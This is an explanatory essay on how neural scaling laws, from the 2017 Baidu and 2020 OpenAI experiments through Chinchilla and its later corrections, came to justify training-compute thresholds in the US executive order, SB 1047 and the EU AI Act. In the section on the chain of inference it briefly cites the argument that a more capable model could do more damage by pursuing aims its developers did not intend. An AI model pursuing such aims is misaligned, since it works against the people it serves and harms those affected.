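# How scaling laws became the case for using training compute as a measure of AI capability

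## What does it mean to let training compute stand for capability?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers have used it as a stand-in for what a model can do. Their rules give a developer legal duties, such as notifying an authority or testing the model for dangerous abilities, once the model's training passes a set number of operations. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (since revoked) and California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 (which the governor vetoed) set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets it at 10^25. Much of the case for such thresholds rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fitted to experiments to relate training compute to the size of a model's prediction errors.

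### How a language model learns

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". It computes these probabilities from the text through a long series of multiplications and additions involving adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion parameters.

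Training sets the model's parameters by repeating one cycle. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program compares these predictions with the actual tokens and computes the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions were. In the backward pass, the program works back through the model to calculate whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and fetches the next batch.

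The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, the loss on that token is 0. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.1 it is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Researchers prefer to measure loss on text kept out of the training data, because a model can do well on training text by memorising it.

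People want language models to answer questions, translate or write software. Researchers call these downstream tasks, to distinguish them from the next-token prediction that training optimises. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One widely used benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Another, TriviaQA, tests general knowledge, and GPT-3 got 71.2% of it right with worked examples in the prompt. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, uses "performance" for technical metrics such as loss and "capabilities" for the ability to complete concrete tasks. This distinction matters because scaling laws in their original form describe loss, while legislators are worried about capabilities.

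Developers train models in phases. Pretraining is the large first run on broad data, which produces a model that can continue almost any text. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the same training cycle on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Training compute excludes inference compute, the operations used to run the finished model for its users.

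### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, especially because many writers use "FLOPs" for both. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A hundred of them running for a week, or one running for a hundred weeks, would perform 1.9 × 10^22.

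So one way to count is to multiply chips by speed by time. Real chips never sustain their advertised speed, though, and the formula needs a correction. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. One of the Commission's worked examples is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP.

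Utilisation is the difficult term, because developers can get it from their logs but outsiders have to guess. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research service also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, put it between 20% and 60% for language models. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, suggests 30% for large language models.

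The other way to count ignores the hardware and starts from the model. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because at every layer of the model the program has to work out two things: how the loss depends on that layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. Each costs about as much as the forward pass did, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP. That gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

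C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues give 174.6 billion parameters (the exact figure behind the rounded 175) and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (174.6 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

A thousand A100s at 30% utilisation would need about 39 days to train GPT-3. Its training compute is about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold and less than a three-hundredth of the American one. Later models soon used much more. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Google's PaLM, eight times GPT-3's total. By the same formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B of 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25, which is between the European and American thresholds. This kind of growth comes from every term of the hardware formula except utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that in a typical year the number of chips per training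 run rose by a factor of about 1.7, the length of the run by 1.5 and the speed of the chips by 1.4.

The factor of 6 is an approximation, and its main omission is the computation that relates each token to the others in a long passage. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the short formula with a detailed count that includes this computation and came to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more. Using the wrong parameter count, P, can cause a much larger error. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, so the formula should count only the active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, puts the model's training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25,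 which is thirty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

These numbers are accurate enough for thresholds that are a factor of ten apart, except when a model is very close to a threshold. Erben and colleagues did both calculations for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method accurate to within 30%.

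The total also depends on which operations are counted. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, on the grounds that scaling laws describe pretraining and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute when they wrote. The AI Act counts post-training too. The choice makes no difference for GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune.

Because the formula for training compute multiplies parameters by tokens, very different models can have nearly the same total. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but it trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its total of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP is slightly higher than GPT-3's. The total doesn't show how the developer divided the operations between the size of the model and the amount of text.

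### A number known before the model exists

A proxy is a quantity people measure because the one they care about is hard to measure. Police test a driver's breath for alcohol because they have no instrument for impaired judgement. Training compute is a proxy for capability. Regulators would like to know what a model can do, but they count the operations used to train it instead.

A benchmark needs a finished model to run on, so the results arrive after the developer has paid for the training and holds something that others might steal or misuse. Training compute can be estimated before a large run starts, either from the number of parameters and tokens the developer has chosen or from the number of chips it has reserved and for how long. Erben and colleagues think that developers can typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. The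 AI Act relies on developers knowing this in advance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the threshold.

Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. Training operations are easy to count, and outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, can check the count without seeing how the model works. Because operations cost money, a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler also argue that developers will find the measure hard to evade, because using fewer operations to stay under the threshold generally produces a less capable model. This argument assumes that compute governs capability, so it can't independently support using compute as a proxy.

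Heim and Koessler give training compute a fairly modest role as an initial filter. Exceeding a compute threshold brings a model to the regulator's attention, and tests of the model itself then help determine which precautions the developer must take. Such a filter can work even if it catches some harmless models, as long as it misses few dangerous ones.

### The chain of inference

Between a number of operations and a legal duty lie four claims:

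1. More training compute gives a lower loss.
2. A lower loss gives more ability at the tasks people care about.
3. More ability brings more danger.
4. Therefore a line drawn in FLOP picks out the models that regulators should watch.

The claims need different kinds of evidence. A laboratory can measure both compute and loss, and a scaling law directly describes how one changes with the other. Ability differs from loss, which is an average over an enormous number of tokens, most of them unremarkable. A regulator may care about one narrow skill, such as finding security flaws in software, so the second claim helps only if skills like that one improve when the average does.

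Heim and Koessler give three reasons to expect a model's danger to grow with its capability. People can use many useful skills, most obviously hacking, to do harm. A more capable model can do more damage if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. And people will use a capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures will do more harm. The actual harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well others can defend themselves.

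Even if each link in the chain holds as a tendency, compute may not track ability, because two correlations that share a variable do not guarantee a third. Suppose that, across some group of models, compute has a correlation of 0.7 with low loss, and low loss has a correlation of 0.7 with ability. The correlation between compute and ability could still be anywhere from about zero to 1, so using compute as a proxy for ability requires checking that correlation directly. Heim and Koessler accept that the connection weakens along the chain, calling compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm".

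The legal conclusion also goes beyond what a scaling law establishes. A scaling law describes what happens when researchers use more operations while keeping the type of model and the training method fixed. But a statute applies one number to models from many developers, who use different data and methods. It also applies that number for years, so 10^25 operations would have to identify much the same sort of model at the end of that time as at the beginning.

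## What did the 2020 scaling laws show about compute and loss?

The claim that more training compute lowers loss rests on experiments in which researchers train many models, from tiny to large, and compare their losses. OpenAI published the best-known of these experiments in 2020. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had found the basic pattern three years earlier, but they measured the effect of data, not compute.

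### The Baidu experiments

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues studied how much error falls as the training set grows. They cut a large training set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model that did best with each portion. They repeated this for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments took about 50 years of chip time.

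In all four fields the error followed a power law, meaning that each time the data grew by a given factor, the error shrank by a fixed factor that depended on the exponent. Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and at 0.5 ten times the data would cut the error by 68%. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35, with the lowest in language. For models that predict the next word the exponent was 0.066, so ten times as much text cut the loss by only 14%.

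Better designs lowered the whole loss curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of network had almost the same exponent for word prediction. For models that predict single characters, changing the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) lowered the loss by about 5% at every amount of data but left the exponent nearly unchanged.

### The OpenAI experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how loss changed with parameters, data and compute. They worked mainly with Transformers, the type of neural network that GPT-3 uses. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that only convert tokens and their positions into numbers. The dataset had about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A standard run had 250,000 training steps of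 about half a million tokens each. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 10^21 FLOP for the largest model.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fitted separate power laws relating loss (L) to the number of parameters (P), the number of tokens in the dataset (D) and training compute (C). In the table, C is in FLOP, converted from the paper's own unit, and the last column is calculated from the exponents.

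| What limits the model | Fitted law | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / P)^0.076 | loss falls by 16% |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | loss falls by 20% |
| Compute | L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050 | loss falls by 11% |

Each law holds only while the other factors aren't limiting the loss. If a developer keeps enlarging the model without adding text, the loss soon stops falling. Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to be split between a larger model and more training.

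Kaplan and colleagues based the compute law on the lowest loss that any of their models reached with a given amount of compute, so a model whose size doesn't suit its budget will have a higher loss than the law gives. They also corrected the compute figures, because processing the same number of tokens at every step had wasted some operations. The correction changes the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050, the value they recommended for predictions.

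### What ten times the compute buys

On an ordinary graph, a power law of this kind falls steeply and then flattens out. Researchers usually draw it on a log-log plot, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by the same factor, for instance from 10^19 to 10^20 to 10^21. Taking logarithms of both sides of the compute law gives

log L = 0.050 × log(2.7 × 10^28) − 0.050 × log C

which is the equation of a straight line with a slope of −0.050. That is a very shallow slope. Ten steps to the right, meaning ten billion times the compute, bring the loss down by half a step, or a factor of about three.

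Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.891, so the loss falls by 11%. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.794, a fall of 21%. A model with a loss of 3.00 would go to 2.67 and then to 2.38. The probability it typically assigns to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) would rise from 5.0% to 6.9% and then to 9.2%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

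These gains are small but easy to tell from noise. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that retraining the same model from a different random start changes the loss by about 0.02, while the tenfold increase in this example lowers it by 0.33.

The shallow slope also means that it takes a lot of extra compute to match a small improvement from any other source. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model with 6 very wide layers to one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. They found that the losses were within 3% of each other and concluded that a model's shape hardly matters. By their own exponent, though, lowering the loss by 3% through compute alone would take about 1.8 times as much compute. Matching the 5% that the Baidu group gained from a different optimiser would take about 2.8 times as much, if the same exponent applied to its models. So a developer with a slightly better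 method could match a rival who used much more compute.

### Dividing a budget

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. For every tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model about five times larger and training it on only about twice as much text, because larger models reach a given loss with less data. The most compute-efficient way to reach a low loss was therefore to train a very large model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

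Later experiments overturned this split in favour of much more text, but the choice of model size had a fairly small effect on the loss. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the recommended size needed at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss, and 20% more compute lowers the loss by less than 1%.

### GPT-3 as a test

Within months, GPT-3 provided a stronger test of the fitted curve, using training runs that had not been used to fit it. Brown and colleagues followed the recommended split of compute between model size and data, training much larger models on fewer tokens than was usual. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, partly to check whether the loss would keep following a power law. The largest used roughly 270 times the compute of the largest standard run in the earlier experiments.

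Brown and colleagues reported that the loss deviated only slightly from the predicted line as training compute grew another hundredfold. For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the earlier law gives a loss of 1.76, while the curve OpenAI fitted to the new models, with an exponent of 0.048, gives 1.73. The comparison is rough, because the new models trained on a different mixture of text and could take in passages twice as long. Still, the prediction remained close despite those changes and the increase in size, which makes this the best evidence from 2020 that the compute law could predict new runs as well as describe past ones.

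### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tried the same approach on other kinds of data. They trained Transformers to predict the next piece of an image, a video, an image with its caption, or the answer to a computer-generated maths problem. The loss again fell smoothly with compute, but for most of these data they had to add a constant to the formula:

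L = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

Here C₀ and α are fitted numbers, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because even a perfect model can't fully predict what comes next in any data. Only the part of the loss above L∞ follows a pure power law, so, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes, fitting a power law is not generally the same as fitting a straight line on a log-log plot.

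The floor greatly affects how much extra compute lowers the total loss. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, Henighan and colleagues found a floor of 2.21 and an exponent of 0.10, twice the exponent for language. Ten times the compute therefore removes 21% of the loss above the floor. But at 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP the loss is only 0.14 above the floor, so a tenfold increase from there lowers the total by little more than 1%.

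Loss on language must have a floor too, since nobody can predict every word of a text. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate that floor even with GPT-3's results, because the curve had not yet begun to bend. The figure of 11% per factor of ten was measured in a range where the floor had no noticeable effect, so it would overstate the gains closer to the floor.

The best model size grew at a similar rate for all the kinds of data, roughly as compute to the power 0.7, which Henighan and colleagues had not expected. This similarity suggests that the pattern comes from something general about training Transformers rather than from a peculiarity of English text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* supports that interpretation with models trained on random walks, which are sequences made by moving at random from point to point in a network. Power laws fit these models' losses about as well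 as they fit those of language models.

### How far the evidence reaches

The 2020 experiments showed that, for Transformers trained by one general recipe, the lowest loss reachable on text like their training text falls as a power law of compute. This held up to about 10^21 FLOP in the first experiments and 3 × 10^23 with GPT-3. The finding is limited to that type of model and training, loss on that kind of text, and that range of compute.

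The restriction to text similar to the training data is the mildest. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a general sample of the web. The loss was somewhat higher on these texts, but as the models grew it fell in parallel with the loss on text like the training data. Similarly, Henighan and colleagues found that models of different sizes did about equally well on maths problems harder than those in training if they had reached the same training loss.

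The type of model and the training setup matter more. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. These matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, so they needed a separate curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists the mixture of data, the optimiser and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) as other factors that can affect the result. The tokenizer particularly complicates comparisons between developers, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Two companies' published losses are therefore not directly comparable, and the constant 2.7 × 10^28 in the compute law has no meaning outside these experiments.

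Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If compute is split between model size and data as they recommended, the amount of training text grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. They estimated that this happens at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail there or earlier. GPT-3's training compute is just below the central estimate, while the European regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American one of 10^26 are above even the upper end of the range. Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction with images and suspected that the best balance between model size and data would change at larger scales. The experiments that first made the case for compute therefore did not reach either threshold, and the researchers expected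 their formulas to fail before that point.

Extrapolation also gets less certain with distance, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows with simulated runs. Kaplan and colleagues gave two exponents for compute, 0.050 and 0.057. Over a tenfold increase in compute, these predict falls in loss of 11% and 12%. Over the 10,000-fold increase from their largest run to the European threshold, they predict 37% and 41%. Choosing between such values is hard because, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), quite different sets of constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. Kaplan and colleagues also had no theory of why the laws hold, and they wrote that without one it was difficult to say when the laws could be trusted.

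### A curve without a step

The evidence for a smooth trend is that the measured losses lie close to the fitted power law. The curve's own smoothness is not evidence, because every power law is smooth. Kaplan and colleagues found that power laws fitted their results much better than logarithmic curves did, and they saw no departure from the trend among their largest models.

The OpenAI researchers found one irregularity, a visible lump in the curve at around 10^15 FLOP, where the best model changes from one layer to two. They left the one-layer models out of the fit. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes stranger curves elsewhere, including some that start out flat and others that fall, rise and then fall again. No such shapes appeared in the upper range of the OpenAI language experiments.

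Henighan and colleagues also tracked the loss on a thousand individual images, because an average can fall smoothly even when the individual losses do not. The loss on nearly every image fell along the same kind of smooth curve as the average. They found the same result in a quick check of randomly chosen text passages.

This smooth curve gives no reason to set a legal threshold at one amount of compute rather than another. If the compute law still held at 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 10% more than that would have a loss about 1% lower than a model trained with 10% less. The curve has no bend or jump there or at 10^26. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* summarises the evidence as showing that compute "corresponds to performance, with occasional surprising leaps", but the 2020 loss curves contain no such leaps, so any leaps would have to be in what models can do. Kaplan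 and colleagues warned that a steadily falling loss might hide qualitative changes in capability, much as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it.

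## What did Chinchilla change, and why did rules move from parameters to operations?

For two years after the OpenAI experiments, developers put most of their extra compute into larger models, as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. After GPT-3, Google's DeepMind laboratory built Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia built MT-NLG, with 530 billion. All three models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of text was nearly constant, training compute was roughly proportional to parameter count, so ranking models by parameters or by operations gave the same order.

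*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) found that training large models on too little text was a poor use of compute. The paper presented Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla took about the same number of operations to train and did better on nearly every test.

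### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed number of operations between parameters and tokens. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways.

In its first method, the Chinchilla paper trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and tracked the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it found the run with the lowest loss. It then fitted power laws to estimate how the model size and token count of those runs grew with compute.

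For its second method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" set nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each, so larger models saw fewer tokens. For each budget, the plot of loss against model size forms a valley, because a very small model can't make full use of the text and a very large one sees too little of it. The paper fitted a parabola to each valley and measured how the lowest point shifted as the budget grew.

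For the third method they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P and D are parameters and tokens, and E is the floor on the loss. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a limited amount of text. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

If compute is fixed at C = 6PD, enlarging the model shrinks the second term and raises the third. Substituting D = C/(6P) and setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest where

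αA / P^α = βB / D^β

The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of text as C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to 0.5.

The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. The ratio of tokens to parameters then stays the same at every compute budget, and it was roughly 20 under the first two methods. The second method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code.

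### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the three methods put the best model size at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues took the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the MMLU exam questions, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another large collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

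The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, a slightly different tokenizer and a slightly different mixture of text. Its larger training set was more likely to contain passages from the tests, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to its lower loss on standard texts than to its exam results. They had only these two runs at full scale, but a smaller experiment better isolated the effect of how compute was split between parameters and data. Using 10^21 FLOP for each, they trained a model with 4.7 billion parameters, about the size Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended, and one with 2.8 billion, about the size they recommended themselves. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

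### Why the 2020 split was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the 2020 models had under 100 million parameters, and that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at larger compute budgets.

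The learning-rate explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected its method one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. On text resembling OpenAI's, the reproduction gave an exponent of 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for inefficient batches.

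The first correction was to count the operations in the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into probabilities for each token. Kaplan and colleagues had left these operations out. They hardly matter in a large model, but in the smallest ones they were up to about 90% of the total. Leaving them out made the best models for small compute budgets look smaller than they were, so the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70.

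Every model in the 2020 study had the same 3,000-step warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises. For small models, this was at least as long as the whole ideal run, so they needed extra text to finish it. Shortening the warmup for smaller models then lowered the exponent to 0.60.

Porian and colleagues then matched the learning rate's decay to the length of each run, as DeepMind's explanation required, but the exponent barely changed, reaching 0.57. They closed the rest of the gap by tuning the batch size and other optimiser settings for each model size. The exponent was then 0.52, and 0.50 on a second dataset, even with a constant learning rate after warmup.

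All three real causes distorted the results most for the smallest models. This gave the fitted line the wrong slope, so its error grows the further it is extended.

### Checks on the Chinchilla fit

The DeepMind analysis had a mistake of its own. At Chinchilla's scale the published formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagrees with the other two methods and with the 20 that Chinchilla actually used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again:

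L = 1.82 + 482 / P^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper made the fit even worse. Besiroglu and colleagues had become suspicious partly because the reported interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Their own constants are also imprecise. The one they estimated at 2085 has a standard error of about 1,300.

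Other checks have supported the rule of 20 more than one might expect. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differ from a standard calculation by up to 15.2%, but that both sets of counts give a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a somewhat different formula to the same models and gets a ratio of about 36, but it agrees that model size and training text should grow at nearly the same rate. The best ratio also depends on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study that found the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

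The second method has a flaw too, because the valleys aren't true parabolas. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the runs that Meta had used to plan Llama 3.1 405B and compared the result with a direct fit of the formula. The parabolas gave a token count about 60% too high. The paper estimates that this error would waste only 6.5% of the compute, because the bottom of the valley is fairly flat.

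The finding that model size and training text should grow together is well supported, but the best ratio could reasonably be anywhere from about 15 to 40 tokens per parameter. For a legal threshold, that uncertainty matters much less than the difference between a ratio of 20 and Gopher's ratio of 1.

### The optimal model at each threshold

With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20P, and the formula for training compute becomes

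C = 6 × P × 20P = 120P², so P = √(C / 120)

At 20 tokens per parameter, the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a model of about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, and 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues projected nearly the same sizes, with 280 billion parameters at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a trillion at 1.27 × 10^26. At 36 tokens per parameter, the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP models would have about 215 billion and 680 billion parameters.

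By contrast, the 2020 split recommends 4.68 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOP. Extrapolating from there with an exponent of 0.73 gives about 3.9 trillion parameters at 10^25 FLOP, trained on only about 430 billion tokens of text. Anyone who expected developers to follow that advice would have looked for dangerous models among those with trillions of parameters.

### When the largest model isn't the best

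The corrected formula shows what happened to the ranking of models. It predicts the losses below from each combination of model size and amount of training text. These losses aren't measurements, because the four models also differed in other ways.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss by the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.99 |
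| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla ranks last by parameters but first by the formula. Ranking by compute comes closer, placing Chinchilla above GPT-3 and Gopher but still below MT-NLG. The benchmark results support the formula on this last comparison, since Chinchilla beat MT-NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues had scores for both.

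Training compute overstates MT-NLG's capability because it counts wasted operations along with useful ones. By the corrected formula, a run that divided its compute well between parameters and training data could have reached MT-NLG's loss with 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of what MT-NLG used. Compute is a better measure than parameter count, but it ranks models reliably only when their developers divided it in similar ways.

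### Parameter counts in the law

The American executive order of 2023 and the European AI Act of 2024 both came after Chinchilla but still contain parameter counts. Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model", its term for a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, as having at least tens of billions of parameters, among other features. Its reporting duties applied only from 10^26 training operations, which limited them to a few of the models that met the parameter count. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about one eight-thousandth of the reporting threshold.

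The AI Act uses parameters in two places. Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treats models with "at least a billion of parameters" as general-purpose if they were also trained on a large amount of data. This broad category carries lighter duties than the one that begins at 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, the list includes the number of parameters along with training data, training compute, capabilities and number of users.

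Developers can easily check whether a model has a billion parameters, but Recital 98 gives no figure for "a large amount of data", so they cannot tell from it whether a particular small model is covered.

### From a billion parameters to 10^23 operations

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission replaced the two conditions with one. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that threshold because it was roughly the compute developers then used to train a model of about a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It supported this with figures for eight widely used models, which it did not name. The ratios in the table's last column are calculated from those figures, and the dashes mark models whose compute the Commission estimated from chip-hours.

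| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 0.75 × 10^23 | 870 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3,800 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 4,800 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 21,000 |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 12,000 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | – | 1.0 × 10^23 | – |
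| H | 1 billion | – | 6.5 × 10^23 | – |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 60,000 |

The model with the most parameters used the least training compute and is the only one below the new line. The model with the fewest parameters used nearly twice as much. The figure for Model H looks doubtful, since a language model of its size would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that many operations. The assumed 50% utilisation may be too high, or the chip-hours may include work that the short formula leaves out. The compute figures for the other seven models are still within a factor of five of one another.

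The threshold also depends on which models the Commission considered representative. It proposed a lower threshold during its public consultation, when its reference models included several trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It later raised the threshold after dropping those models because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

The Commission's figure does not come from the Chinchilla rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The Commission's figure is more than 800 times higher, which for a model of that size corresponds to almost 17,000 tokens per parameter.

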